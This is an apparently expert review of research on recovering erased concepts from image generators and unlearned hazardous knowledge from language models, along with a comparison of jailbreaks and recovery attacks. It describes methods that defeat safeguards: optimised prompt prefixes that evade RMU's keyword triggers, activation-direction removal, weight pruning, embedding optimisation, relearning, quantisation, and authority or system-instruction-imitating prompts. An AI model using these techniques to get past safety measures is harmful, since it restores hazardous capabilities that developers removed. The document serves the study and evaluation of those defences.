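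A learned embedding may carry the concept in from the example pictures instead of recovering it from the model. This is more plausible when the input can hold more information. Ten tokens from Stable Diffusion's vocabulary of about 49,000 hold at most 156 bits, about as much as 20 typed characters. If ten odd tokens produce a detailed parachute, nearly all of the detail must come from the model. By contrast, a learned embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, and the attack fits them to pictures of the concept that was supposed to be erased. Weng and colleagues learned a separate embedding for each picture. Such an embedding might supply the shape of an aeroplane to a model that had lost that concept but could still draw wings, metal and sky.

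One of their tests counts against the simplest form of this objection. When they learned the embeddings on the original model and then used them on the ESD model, the recovery rate was only 41.2%. If the embeddings were self-contained descriptions of an aeroplane, they should have transferred better between two such similar models. But slightly altering the example pictures raised the rate to 74.0%, so the rate depends heavily on how the embedding was fitted. The test also can't rule out that an embedding learned on the erased model produces an aeroplane by combining other things the model has learned.

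A control like the one *UNO* used for retraining attacks would settle whether this attack recovers aeroplanes or teaches the model to draw them. It would use a generator trained on the same data with every aeroplane left out. If the same attack, with the same example pictures, made that generator draw aeroplanes as often as the erased model did, the attack would be teaching them. Retraining language models raises the same problem. An easier check would be to learn the embedding from side views only and see whether the erased model can draw a convincing aeroplane from above.

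### Erasure trained against attacks

Developers responded by running these attacks during erasure. Yin and colleagues describe the general method as a two-stage loop. The program first searches for an embedding that still produces the concept, using a loss like UnlearnDiffAtk's. It then changes the weights so that this embedding no longer produces the concept, and repeats the search on the changed model.

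AdvUnlearn (2024) applies adversarial training mainly to the text encoder, and STEREO (2025) alternates between searching for new tokens that bring back an erased concept and erasing the concept again. RECE (2024) also looks for embeddings that regenerate the concept, but it calculates the changes to the cross-attention weights directly, without training.

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested all three on Van Gogh's style. The table gives the percentage of pictures that a classifier of 129 painting styles labelled as Van Gogh's.

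| Attack | Unmodified model | ESD | RECE | AdvUnlearn | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary prompt) | 76 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 90 | 6 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| P4D | 94 | 30 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 96 | 32 | 64 | 2 | 0 |
| Concept Inversion | 60 | 8 | 40 | 44 | 4 |

RECE did worse than ESD here, although it was designed to be more robust. AdvUnlearn stopped almost every attack that used real tokens, but Concept Inversion still recovered the style in 44% of cases, probably because retraining a text encoder leaves the image-generating network able to produce the style. STEREO stopped nearly every attack in the table but made other pictures somewhat worse. Its FID, a measure of how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, was 15.8, compared with 14.0 for the unmodified model.

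The first column also shows that the recovered fraction can overstate recovery. For UnlearnDiffAtk on RECE, the fraction is (64 − 18)/(76 − 18), or 79%. But the attack raised the unmodified model's score from 76% to 96%, so part of the apparent recovery comes from a more effective prompt. It is fairer to compare each attack's result on an erased model with its result on the original.

Training against attacks takes a lot of computation because every round includes a full search. AdvUnlearn saves time by using a single noisy picture at each step of the search instead of averaging over several. Yin and colleagues tested this shortcut on three partly erased models. With ten samples per step, the search found embeddings whose pictures scored 26.2 on average for similarity to the concept. The score fell to 25.0 with one fresh sample per step and to 23.8 with one sample reused throughout. Searches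 that use fewer samples therefore miss some of what remains of the concept, and training can't remove what the search hasn't found. Yin and colleagues' own method adds a penalty that keeps the embedding close in meaning to the original word, and it erases a concept in four minutes.

Two designs from 2026 avoid searching for attack prompts. In one of them, *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) retrain the text encoder so that a second network can't distinguish prompts containing the concept from matching prompts without it. This takes seconds, and they report that it resists prompt attacks better than the methods they compared it with. They also derive a mathematical bound on how often the concept appears, but it covers only a particular distribution of prompts. TEA doesn't change the part of the model that generates images, so anything that part learned about the concept remains, and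 anyone who has the weights could put the original text encoder back.

*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRuST, a method that does change the drawing network. Earlier methods chose which neurons to retrain at the start, but Mansi and colleagues found that the neurons most relevant to a concept changed significantly with each update, so TRuST chooses them again at every step. It can also erase a combination, such as a child drinking beer, while keeping the model's ability to draw children and beer separately. They report attack success rates up to 14 times lower than those of earlier methods, including against attackers who adapt to the defence. TRuST still works on the cross-attention layers, where text enters the network.

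### Starting from a chosen noise

Weng and colleagues designed M-ErasureBench because people also use image generators without relying on words. To edit a photograph, for example, a program can run the generation process backwards to find the noise from which the model would have produced it. This is called inversion. The benchmark inverts pictures of an erased concept, then uses the model from which the concept was erased to generate images from the resulting noise.

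With an empty prompt, the concept came back in 92.9% of pictures from ESD, 94.9% from UCE and 94.4% from Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts and had limited the Ring-A-Bell attack to 14.8%. Weng and colleagues conclude, much as Sharma and others had in 2024, that current methods mainly disrupt the link between text and image. They propose a defence that finds the part of an unfinished picture associated with the concept and replaces it with fresh noise. This reduced the three rates to between 35% and 54%. The defence works only during image generation and doesn't change the weights, so someone running their own copy of the model could leave it out.

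These recovery rates are the highest in the benchmark, but the objection about imported concepts is also strongest here, because the starting noise is large enough to hold the whole picture. It contains 16,384 numbers, the same number as the compressed picture.

Xiang and colleagues improved inversion in two papers. *TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) corrected an error in the standard procedure. Calculating the latent at step *t* exactly requires the model's prediction for that same latent, which isn't known yet. The standard procedure substitutes the prediction from the previous step, and without a prompt to guide the model, the errors build up. TINA instead adjusts the latent until it satisfies the exact equation. Xiang and colleagues described successful regeneration as definitive proof that the visual knowledge persisted.

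By August they had in effect withdrawn that claim. For TINA+, they ran the same procedures on an untrained network with random weights. A classifier still recognised Van Gogh's style in 48% of the pictures made with standard inversion, and Taylor Swift in 86%. With TINA, the rates were 60% and 88%. An untrained network may predict very little noise, in which case inversion only fades the picture slightly at each step and generation restores it. The resulting "noise" would then be a faint copy of the picture. M-ErasureBench used standard inversion without this control, so its rates above 90% can't be read as measures of what the erased models retain.

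TINA+ tries to exclude such copies by checking the size of the latent. If *D* is the number of entries in the latent, the expected sum of their squares at step *t* is

ᾱₜ × ‖*z*₀‖² + (1 − ᾱₜ) × *D*

If *D* is 16,000, the sum for the clean picture is 8,000 and ᾱₜ is 0.5, then the expected sum is 12,000, with a standard deviation of about 126. TINA+ penalises a latent whose sum is more than ten standard deviations below the expected one, which here means below about 10,700. A faint copy of the picture would have a sum far lower than that. With this penalty and some ordinary noise added at the start, the success rate on the random network fell to zero for both concepts.

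The TINA+ attack recovered Van Gogh's style in 60% of cases from a model erased with ESD, 68% with AdvUnlearn and 46% with STEREO, compared with 76% from the unmodified model. It also brought back Taylor Swift's face in 94% of pictures from a model erased with STEREO, where all five prompt attacks in the comparison scored zero. The attack also worked on PixArt, a generator with a different architecture. After Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, ordinary prompts produced none, but TINA+ recovered 42 out of 50.

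A random network is a useful but very weak control because it can't draw anything. An erased model can still draw almost everything else, so it might rebuild an unfamiliar picture from the general shapes and textures it has learned. The model trained without the concept would be a better control here too. TINA+ also reproduces only particular pictures that the attacker already has, which is a lesser ability than drawing new aeroplanes on request.

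The choice of judge can affect results even more than the choice of control. For explicit images, the TINA+ study used the nudity detector NudeNet and reported success rates of 76% for UnlearnDiffAtk against ESD and 97% for TINA+ against STEREO. In VisualErase, the same group found that NudeNet often flagged censored or harmless pictures, and replaced it with a model that judges the whole image. The rates fell to 5.6% and 47.5%. Under the new judge, however, TINA+ had a success rate of only 42.4% on the unmodified model, so STEREO had offered no protection against it.

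### Erasing without the word

VisualErase is the group's answer to its own attack. Instead of retraining the model on what to do with a word, it retrains it on what to do with a picture. For each of 100 pictures in Van Gogh's style, Xiang and colleagues made ten realistic versions of the same scene. They then added noise to the original and trained the network to predict whatever noise would lead to the realistic version:

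target = (*z*ₜ − α × *z*ᵣ) / σ

where *z*ᵣ is the latent of the realistic version, and α and σ are the shares of picture and noise in the mixture. With single numbers, suppose the painting is 6, the realistic version is 2, α is 0.8, σ is 0.6 and the noise is 1. The mixture is 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 1, or 5.4, and the target is (5.4 − 1.6)/0.6, about 6.3. A network that predicts 6.3 will arrive at 2 instead of 6.

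The training does this once with the original prompt and once with an empty one. TINA+ succeeded in 66% of cases after training with the original prompt alone, 2% after training with the empty prompt alone, and none after training with both. When the training could change only the weights that bring text into the cross-attention layers, TINA+ still succeeded in 46% of cases. This is probably the most direct evidence that editing the connection to words leaves much of the concept behind, because the training objective was the same whichever weights could change.

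All seven attacks the researchers tried had a 0% success rate at recovering Van Gogh's style from the finished model, which had an FID of 14.7. For Taylor Swift, no attack succeeded more than 8% of the time, and the researchers judged that every success from three of the prompt attacks was a face classifier error.

Even this doesn't show that the style has gone. VisualErase trains the model to steer away from Van Gogh's style when given a partly finished painting in that style, and recognising such a painting may take similar knowledge to producing one. None of the seven attacks changes the model's weights, but Weng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by George and others which found that fine-tuning on a few examples could revive erased concepts. *UNO*'s control suggests that, for faces at least, the revival draws partly on knowledge left in the model. The same team designed VisualErase and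 the strongest attack it faced, which leaves open how it would do against an attack adapted to it.

How much of a concept survives therefore depends on the method. TEA leaves the concept in place because it doesn't change the network that draws the image. The evidence that concepts survive ESD is nearly as strong, because short strings of tokens bring back objects in up to two thirds of cases and are too short to supply the objects themselves. AdvUnlearn blocks those strings but not learned embeddings, so it too has probably blocked the words for a style more thoroughly than it has removed the style. STEREO is harder to judge because in most of these tests only chosen noise defeats it, and noise is the input most able to supply the picture itself.

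## Recovering unlearned knowledge from language models, 2023 to 2026

An attack on an unlearned language model may itself supply the answer it appears to recover, just as an attack on an image generator may supply the picture. This is easier to check with text, because a tester can ask about facts that the attack does not contain. The earliest attacks avoided the problem by adding no information and only searching for the deleted facts in the hidden states passed between the model's layers.

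### Reading answers between the layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into words. The logit lens converts an earlier layer's activations into word probabilities, as though the model ended there. Suppose a developer has made a model forget which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The lens might give "Paris" a probability of 40% after layer 20 but only 2% after layer 21, and the model then names a different city. Someone who can read the activations could still recover the right answer from layer 20.

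Patil, Hase and Bansal used this idea in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?* (2023) to extract supposedly deleted facts. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) describes two of that paper's attacks. The head projection attack reads likely answers from the intermediate layers. The probability delta attack ranks tokens by how much their probability changes between neighbouring layers, so a method that suppresses an answer such as "Paris" late in the model can make it stand out, because its probability falls suddenly.

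Lynch and colleagues reached a similar result in 2024 with probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. According to Łucki and colleagues, the probes extracted knowledge at comparable rates from the original and unlearned models. The first tests of unlearning had relied on simple scores of the model's replies, which can't distinguish a deleted fact from a suppressed one.

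### WMDP, RMU and NPO

Li and colleagues released WMDP in 2024 together with RMU, an unlearning method that became the main target of later attacks. WMDP has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity, along with texts to use as forget and retain sets. The biology texts are scientific papers, and the cybersecurity texts come mostly from GitHub.

RMU retrains only a few of the model's lower layers. It uses a fixed noise vector **u** and a loss with two parts:

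loss = average over forget tokens of ‖*M*(*t*) − *c* × **u**‖² + α × average over retain tokens of ‖*M*(*t*) − *M*₀(*t*)‖²

*M*(*t*) is the list of activations for token *t* in the model being trained, and *M*₀(*t*) is the same list in the original model. The number *c* sets the strength of the noise. The first part moves the activations for hazardous text towards the noise vector. The second part keeps the activations for other text near their original values, and α sets its weight.

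Suppose that each token has just two activations, that **u** is (1, 0) and that *c* is 10. The target for hazardous text is then (10, 0). A token from the forget set starts at (1, 2), so its squared distance from the target is 9² + 2², or 85. Changing only the first number gives (10, 2), and the squared distance falls to 4. This removes 95% of the forget loss but leaves the second number, and anything it encoded, intact. Reducing the second number to zero would lower the loss a little further, but most of the reduction comes from adding noise to the first.

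The layers above receive the noisy activations, and the model answers hazardous questions with gibberish. Łucki and colleagues found that RMU reacts strongly to particular keywords. Once the model detects hazardous text, it distorts the activations for every later token in the prompt.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) works on the output instead. It lowers the probability *P* of each answer in the forget set relative to *P*₀, the probability that the original model gave it:

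loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (*P*/*P*₀)^β)

Gradient ascent, a simpler method, reverses the usual training updates. It pushes log *P* down with the same force however unlikely the answer has become, which can wreck the model. With NPO, the force is 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β), where *r* is *P*/*P*₀. If β is 1, the force starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as before. But plain NPO still quickly ruined the model when Łucki and colleagues tried it, so they added ordinary training on the retain set.

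### Six ways to get the answers back

Łucki and colleagues began with Zephyr, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters that answered 64.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. They attacked its public RMU version and made two more versions, one with NPO and one with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the refusal-training method that learns from pairs of replies. An OpenAI model wrote the training questions from the WMDP texts, and the DPO version learned to prefer one of 80 stock refusals to the correct answer on hazardous subjects.

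The table gives each version's accuracy on the biology questions, with the recovered fraction in brackets. For example, the fraction for the prompt prefix and RMU is (53.9 − 29.9)/(64.4 − 29.9), or about 70%.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8% (6%) | 38.6% (26%) | 48.2% (56%) |
| Prompt prefix found by a modified GCG | 53.9% (70%) | 46.0% (47%) | 49.0% (58%) |
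| Deleting selected weights | 54.0% (70%) | 40.4% (31%) | 50.4% (62%) |
| Removing activation directions | 64.7% (101%) | 45.1% (45%) | 50.7% (62%) |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4% (94%) | 47.4% (51%) | 57.3% (81%) |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | 61.6% (92%) | 52.7% (66%) | 57.0% (80%) |

To find the directions, the researchers gave the original and unlearned models the same forget-set questions and subtracted one model's average activations from the other's at each layer. Removing these directions from the RMU model restored all of its accuracy. (The extra 0.3 points are well within chance on 1,273 questions.) This may work because, as in the simplified example above, RMU mainly adds noise in one direction, so removing that direction leaves the original information. Removing the directions at only the three retrained layers also restored all of the accuracy,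 and removing just the one at the last of those layers still gave 56.7%.

An attacker can recover unlearned knowledge without the original model, which the developer may never release. The researchers compared the RMU model's activations on hazardous questions with its activations on ordinary text, and the directions they found raised its accuracy to between 52.5% and 54.6%.

Deleting weights can also recover unlearned knowledge. The researchers scored each weight for its importance to the hazardous texts and to MMLU, a general knowledge test, then deleted the weights that mattered only for the hazardous texts. This required removing 0.9% of the weights for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for DPO. Accuracy rose, which could happen only if the deleted weights had been suppressing answers that other weights still held.

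NPO resisted recovery best in every row except the logit lens, where RMU was more resistant. Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in this, and they may be right, but NPO also did more damage to the model's general abilities. The NPO model scored 52.1% on MMLU, against 58.1% for the original and 57.1% for RMU. Some of the biology knowledge that the attacks failed to recover may therefore have been lost through this general damage. Removing directions from the NPO model lowered its MMLU score further, to 45.6%, so this attack probably removed some of the accuracy it was meant to restore.

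The result for RMU was similar on the cybersecurity questions, although the gap between the original and unlearned models was smaller. The original model answered 42.6% of the questions correctly, and the RMU model answered 27.7%. Fine-tuning the RMU model on five forget-set examples raised its accuracy to 41.7%, again a recovered fraction of 94%.

### Why ordinary GCG had failed

Li and colleagues had reported that RMU withstood GCG, which uses gradients to search for a string that is normally added after the request. Hazardous text in the request starts to distort an RMU model's activations before the model reaches the string, and the distortion continues through the string and into the reply. The noise also interferes with the search, probably by hiding the small differences between candidate strings. GCG's failure was therefore better evidence of a weakness in the search than of the knowledge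 being gone.

Łucki and colleagues put their string before the question so that the model would not recognise the subject. They also changed the search score to reward strings that brought the model's activations closer to those of the original model. They found each prefix using only six WMDP questions, and a single prefix raised accuracy across the whole test. For RMU, this is the most relevant attack in the table, because finding the prefix requires the weights but using it requires only a prompt.

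The prefixes could get an RMU model to hold a conversation about WMDP questions again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes with the best test scores did not necessarily restore conversation. A score of 53.9% on a multiple-choice test therefore doesn't mean that an attacker would get useful help.

Another experiment supports the idea that RMU reacts to keywords. Disrupting the spelling of a question at regular intervals hardly affected the RMU model's score. Disrupting only the words at which its activations shifted towards the noise brought its score within 2.2 points of the original model's on the same altered questions. This recovery shows that the model still had the knowledge.

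The results also depended on the prompt format. One prefix gave 51.4% accuracy with the markers that normally surround a chat message and 31.2% without them. An early DPO version trained only with the markers scored 28.7% with them and 46.8% without them. A developer who tests a model in just one format can easily mistake behavior specific to that format for a loss of knowledge.

### Optimised embeddings

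An attacker with the weights doesn't have to find real words at all. Schwinn and colleagues leave the model unchanged and adjust the numbers in the input embeddings. As in GCG, the aim is to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing to answer. But the attack changes every number in the added embeddings at once, using the rule

new **e** = **e** − step size × sign(gradient of the loss)

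Suppose an embedding is (0.20, −0.10, 0.50), the gradient is (0.90, −0.03, 0.40) and the step size is 0.01. The update uses only the signs of the gradient, so every number moves by 0.01 and the result is (0.19, −0.09, 0.49). Each step needs only one gradient, whereas GCG also tests hundreds of candidate swaps. The researchers used 100 steps for unlearned models.

Schwinn and colleagues used 55 questions with short answers to test a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They also used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A developer first trains a model on all the authors and then makes it forget some of them. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. Schwinn and colleagues report that their attack extracted considerably more from the unlearned models than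 direct questions did.

The objection that the embedding itself supplies the missing knowledge is weaker for this attack than for Concept Inversion, which fits its embeddings to pictures of the erased concept. This attack fits the embedding only to an agreeable opening, and the researchers made sure that the opening never contained the answer, so the embedding can't have picked up the answer from its target.

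The embedding search can still raise the model's chance of guessing correctly. Schwinn and colleagues checked the reply 20 times during the search and counted a success if the correct answer appeared even once. If a model with no knowledge of the answer had a 5% chance of guessing it at each check, and the guesses were independent, it would succeed on 64% of questions (1 − 0.95²⁰). They also sampled up to 100 replies per question from the same models without changing the embeddings, which gives a fairer comparison than a single direct question. A model never trained on text about Harry Potter would have been an even better control.

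However, they have a good reason to count any success. If a company has promised to delete someone's address, a model that gives the correct address once in 20 tries still reveals it.

### Relearning

Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the whole forget set undoes RMU. This alone is weak evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning, because the model might have learned the material again. Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that a small amount of data, or data only loosely related to the deleted material, can be enough to recover the knowledge.

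The results of Łucki and colleagues with ten retain-set examples are better evidence that knowledge survived than their results with five forget-set examples, because the retain set deliberately excludes the hazardous material. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three versions recovered completely. The training probably only had to weaken a shallow suppression of the knowledge, not rebuild it.

The NPO and DPO figures are less certain because those two versions were fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions in the same form as the test, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format. The researchers did not report the original model's score after the same fine-tuning, which would have shown the size of that effect. The RMU version, which recovered the most, doesn't have this problem because it was fine-tuned on ordinary text.

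Deeb and Roger test relearning more carefully, using independent facts. Suppose a model has been made to unlearn the founding dates of 100 organisations. The attacker retrains it on 80 of the dates and tests it on the other 20, which can't be guessed from the 80. If the original model answered 70% of the 20 correctly, the unlearned model 25%, and the retrained model 60%, retraining has recovered 35 of the 45 lost percentage points, or 78%, on facts that were not in the retraining data. A model that had never learned the dates would have stayed near 25% after the same retraining, apart from any benefit from practising the format.

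Łucki and colleagues report that RMU and two other methods failed this test. The test is also closer to what a real attacker might do, because someone who wants to restore a model's deleted knowledge of a subject can usually find some of it in public and use it to recover the rest.

*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) gives an especially clear example of relearning from unrelated data. Khan and Sohel used gradient ascent to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 forget 400 TOFU questions, which reduced its accuracy on them to 2.8%. They then fine-tuned it for 50 steps on 200 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and accuracy rose to 43.6%. The Alpaca examples contain nothing about TOFU's invented authors, so the answers must have come from the model, unless the accuracy measure also rewards fluent guesses. Accuracy recovered less after two other unlearning methods, rising from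 1.1% to 22.2% and from 3.7% to 11.3%.

### Rounding the weights

Unlearned knowledge can also return without anyone trying to recover it. Developers often store a model's weights with fewer bits, a process called quantisation, so that it runs faster and fits on cheaper hardware. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, explain how this could undo unlearning. Quantisation rounds each weight *w* to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

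rounded weight = Δ × round(*w*/Δ)

If the weight before unlearning and the weight after it round to the same multiple, the change disappears.

For example, suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.7. Four bits can represent the whole numbers from −7 to 7, so the step is 0.7/7, or 0.1. A weight of 0.52 is 5.2 steps, which rounds to 5 and gives 0.5. If unlearning raises the weight to 0.54, or 5.4 steps, it also rounds to 5, so the original and unlearned models end up with the same weight. With eight bits, the numbers run from −127 to 127 and the step is about 0.0055. The two weights then round to 94 and 98 steps, so most of the change remains.

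Unlearning is vulnerable to this because it usually changes the weights only slightly. A method that has to preserve everything in the retain set can't move them far.

But rounding doesn't erase every small change. A change of 0.02 is a fifth of the four-bit step, so if the weights are spread evenly between multiples of the step, about four in five will round to the same values as before the edit. The rest will cross a rounding boundary and move by a full 0.1, five times the intended change. The average change is still 0.02, but it is concentrated in an arbitrary fifth of the weights. Quantisation therefore leaves only a rough version of the edit. Whether the knowledge comes back depends on how much the edit relied on its details, which has to be determined by experiment.

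Zhang and colleagues first reported the effect in the 2024 preprint *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Ranjan and colleagues measured it on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, using a ten-point score for how closely the model reproduced forgotten TOFU text. The original model scored 5.80. NPO reduced this to 2.06, but the score rose to 3.12 with eight-bit weights and 3.68 with four-bit weights, so quantisation reversed 28% and 43% of the reduction. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the four-bit model scored 5.94, slightly above the original.

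There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Ranjan and colleagues report identical scores for the original model on four different datasets, which is very unlikely if they ran each evaluation separately. They also don't give results for a quantised version of the original model, which would be the proper baseline.

Khan and Sohel tested seven unlearning methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and obtained more mixed results. They trained only a small set of added weights, then simulated rounding to four bits. After rounding, accuracy on the forgotten TOFU questions rose from 2.8% to 26.2% for gradient ascent and from 0.8% to 15.1% for a variant that also trains on the retain set. Accuracy on the retained questions hardly changed. For gradient ascent on Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the forgotten questions rose from 9.2% to 39.2%.

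Khan and Sohel also merged the added weights into the model and loaded it with standard four-bit software, as a user would. The forgotten answers did not return, and for gradient ascent, accuracy fell from 7.0% to 1.4%. They acknowledge that the recovery they simulated doesn't occur in merged models, but they still warn that downstream users could recover erased data with a one-line command, a warning that their own test of that procedure doesn't support.

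The claim that eight-bit rounding is harmless also looks doubtful. It rests on a simulation in which models from every unlearning method scored 0% on questions about the knowledge they were meant to forget. But models from three of those methods had barely forgotten anything and still answered about 60% of the questions correctly before rounding. Accurate eight-bit rounding would have left those scores roughly unchanged, so the simulation probably broke the models. With real eight-bit software, the merged gradient-ascent model's accuracy rose from 7.0% to 11.0%, a small recovery.

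They also say that recovery gets worse on harder datasets. On their easiest one, about famous historical figures, simulated four-bit rounding reduced accuracy on the forgotten questions for all three standard methods they list. On the hardest, a set of news articles, the same methods had not forgotten much to begin with. Rounding brought answers back only on TOFU, the third dataset, and the result there varied between training runs. One method scored 5.1%, 14.7% and 10.2% after rounding in three runs that differed only in their random starting point.

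Quantisation can weaken unlearning, but the 2026 results don't establish how often this happens in ordinary use. It is still good practice, as Khan and Sohel advise, for developers to test a model at the precision at which people will run it.

### Questioning unlearned models in 2026

Most of the attacks above require the weights. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested how much an attacker could recover by questioning alone. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on all of TOFU and made it forget two of the 200 authors, using NPO, RMU and two relatives of NPO, SimNPO and AltPO. An 8-billion-parameter Llama then wrote prompts to draw out the 40 forgotten answers and rewrote the prompts that failed. The method resembles PAIR but comes from REBEL, a 2026 attack by Rybak and colleagues.

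The prompts came in eight styles, including role play, appeals to authority, hypothetical questions and text for the model to complete. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. The table compares the results with Forget Quality, a standard TOFU measure of how closely the unlearned model resembles one never trained on the forgotten authors (values near 1 are best).

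| Method | Forget Quality | Average attack success rate | Range across the eight styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5–87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0–85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0–90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0–95.0% |

The attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on the model with no unlearning, so by this measure unlearning had achieved very little. Multiple-choice prompts worked worst for all four methods, while prompts that claimed special authority or imitated system instructions worked best on average. Even the style closest to a plain question succeeded between 77.5% and 82.5% of the time, although the models had supposedly forgotten the answers under ordinary questioning. This discrepancy suggests a problem with one of the two measures.

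The judge probably accounts for part of this. A person checked ten of its decisions and agreed with seven. Of the four replies the person thought revealed nothing, the judge counted two as successes. One of those gave two entirely wrong occupations for an author's parents and still scored 0.739. Four replies are too few to estimate an error rate, but such errors could greatly inflate the measured success rate. If the judge accepted every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, a measured success rate of 73% would mean that the model had revealed the answer only 46% of the time.

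Some answers are also easy to guess. In Gupta and colleagues' main example of a successful recovery, the SimNPO model outputs Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model not trained on any information about him might give the same answer from his name. Another successful recovery is the correct answer that he is male.

Other replies are much harder to explain away, and at least some of the deleted text was clearly still in the models. One model reproduced, word for word, a full sentence about how the professions of another author's parents had shaped his writing. Another named the prize Al-Kuwaiti had won. The judge's scores also had a correlation of 0.924 with the amount of wording that replies shared with the reference answers.

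When Gupta and colleagues translated the questions into seven other languages and asked them plainly, only 2.95% of the replies counted as leaks. They warn against comparing this rate directly with the English results because they scored the replies differently, by overlap in wording, which may miss correct answers in another language. The rate was 10% in German for all four methods and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, a pattern that could reflect shared spelling more than what the models retained.

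Ranjan and colleagues also used adversarial prompts on a Llama 3 model that had unlearned part of TOFU, and reported leakage rates of only 11.6% to 19.8% for three other unlearning methods. The methods, prompts and scoring all differ, so the gap doesn't show which methods forget better, only that a single success rate on TOFU means little without a baseline.

TOFU's Forget Quality metric already requires a model trained on every author except the forgotten ones, so the right baseline is unusually easy to obtain. Gupta and colleagues did not report results for that model with the same prompts and judge. Those results would show how much of the 73% to 84% comes from guesses and scoring errors.

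## How eliciting harm and recovering a capability differ

The same reply can count as a success for a jailbreak but a failure for a recovery attack. Suppose a developer trains one chatbot to refuse questions about when the World Health Organization was founded, and makes another unlearn the date. An attacker gets both to answer "1951". The jailbreak has succeeded because the first chatbot complied, but the recovery attack has failed because the correct year is 1948, and a wrong year is no evidence that the second chatbot still knows the date.

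The attacks therefore optimise for different things. To get past a refusal, GCG raises the probability of an agreeable opening and PAIR raises a judge's score, so the attacker doesn't need to know what a correct answer looks like. A recovery attack more often needs a sample of what is missing, or a model that still has it. Łucki and colleagues used the original model's activations to guide their search for a prefix, and P4D used the original image generator's predictions. Schwinn and colleagues' attack is one exception, because it extracted unlearned answers by optimising only for an agreeable opening.

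Unlearning benchmarks nearly always include reference answers, but dangerous requests seldom have them. Most recovery attacks also require access to the model's weights, whereas most jailbreakers have only a chat window.

A successful jailbreak proves only that the refusal can be bypassed, and a developer with other safeguards may be able to tolerate a few. A sound recovery disproves the claim that the knowledge is gone, even if the attack required access that no customer has. Failed attacks prove much less in either case, because an untried prompt might still work.

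### Compliance without a correct answer

Checking whether a jailbroken model's answer is correct, and not merely compliant, takes expertise. Showing how well the model could have done also requires a version of it without safety training. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

The researchers made models refuse biology or mathematics questions in three ways. They gave some models a system prompt that banned one of the subjects, and fine-tuned others to refuse it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school arithmetic to seem to be about crime, which triggered the model's existing safety training. Because strange wording might itself make a problem harder, they also wrote harmless versions about things like unicorns and magic potions, and kept a problem only if the model could solve that version.

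They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Accuracy under the jailbreak counts only the questions the model agreed to answer. Suppose a model normally solves 90 of 100 problems. Under a jailbreak it attempts 80 and solves 36 of them, so its accuracy is 45% and the jailbreak tax, the relative drop in accuracy, is (90 − 45)/90, or 50%. The attack success rate is 80%, but the attacker gets only 36 correct answers.

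In the experiments, the jailbreak tax, or the loss of accuracy from jailbreaking, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Fine-tuning and many-shot prompts largely preserved accuracy, while PAIR caused some of the largest losses. A jailbreak's success rate was a poor predictor of the tax. PAIR and TAP got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the reworded arithmetic problems, but jailbreaks lowered its accuracy by up to 26%.

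Some attacks cause almost no loss of ability, so the refusal training can't have done much damage, and the loss seen with other attacks must come mainly from the attacks themselves. With PAIR, part of the loss may come from the second model that rewrites the prompt, because rewriting an arithmetic problem can change its answer. Nikolić and colleagues also tried a version of PAIR that told this second model to change only the context around the question.

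The tax can understate how much an attack reduces a model's accuracy. It will be misleadingly low if the attack gets through only on easy questions. Many-shot prompts had a low tax, but with one system prompt they worked on fewer than 20% of the WMDP biology questions. Guessing also limits how high the tax can go in multiple-choice tests. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 normally answered 79.2% of those questions correctly, so an attack that destroyed all its knowledge would leave it guessing at 25%, for a tax of only 68%.

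Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that the jailbreak tax shrinks in more capable models. For most attacks, it was about as high on the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as on the 8-billion-parameter version. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues reported the opposite for their company's models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers rather than academic papers, on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. To imitate a determined attacker, they combined each jailbreak with ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result.

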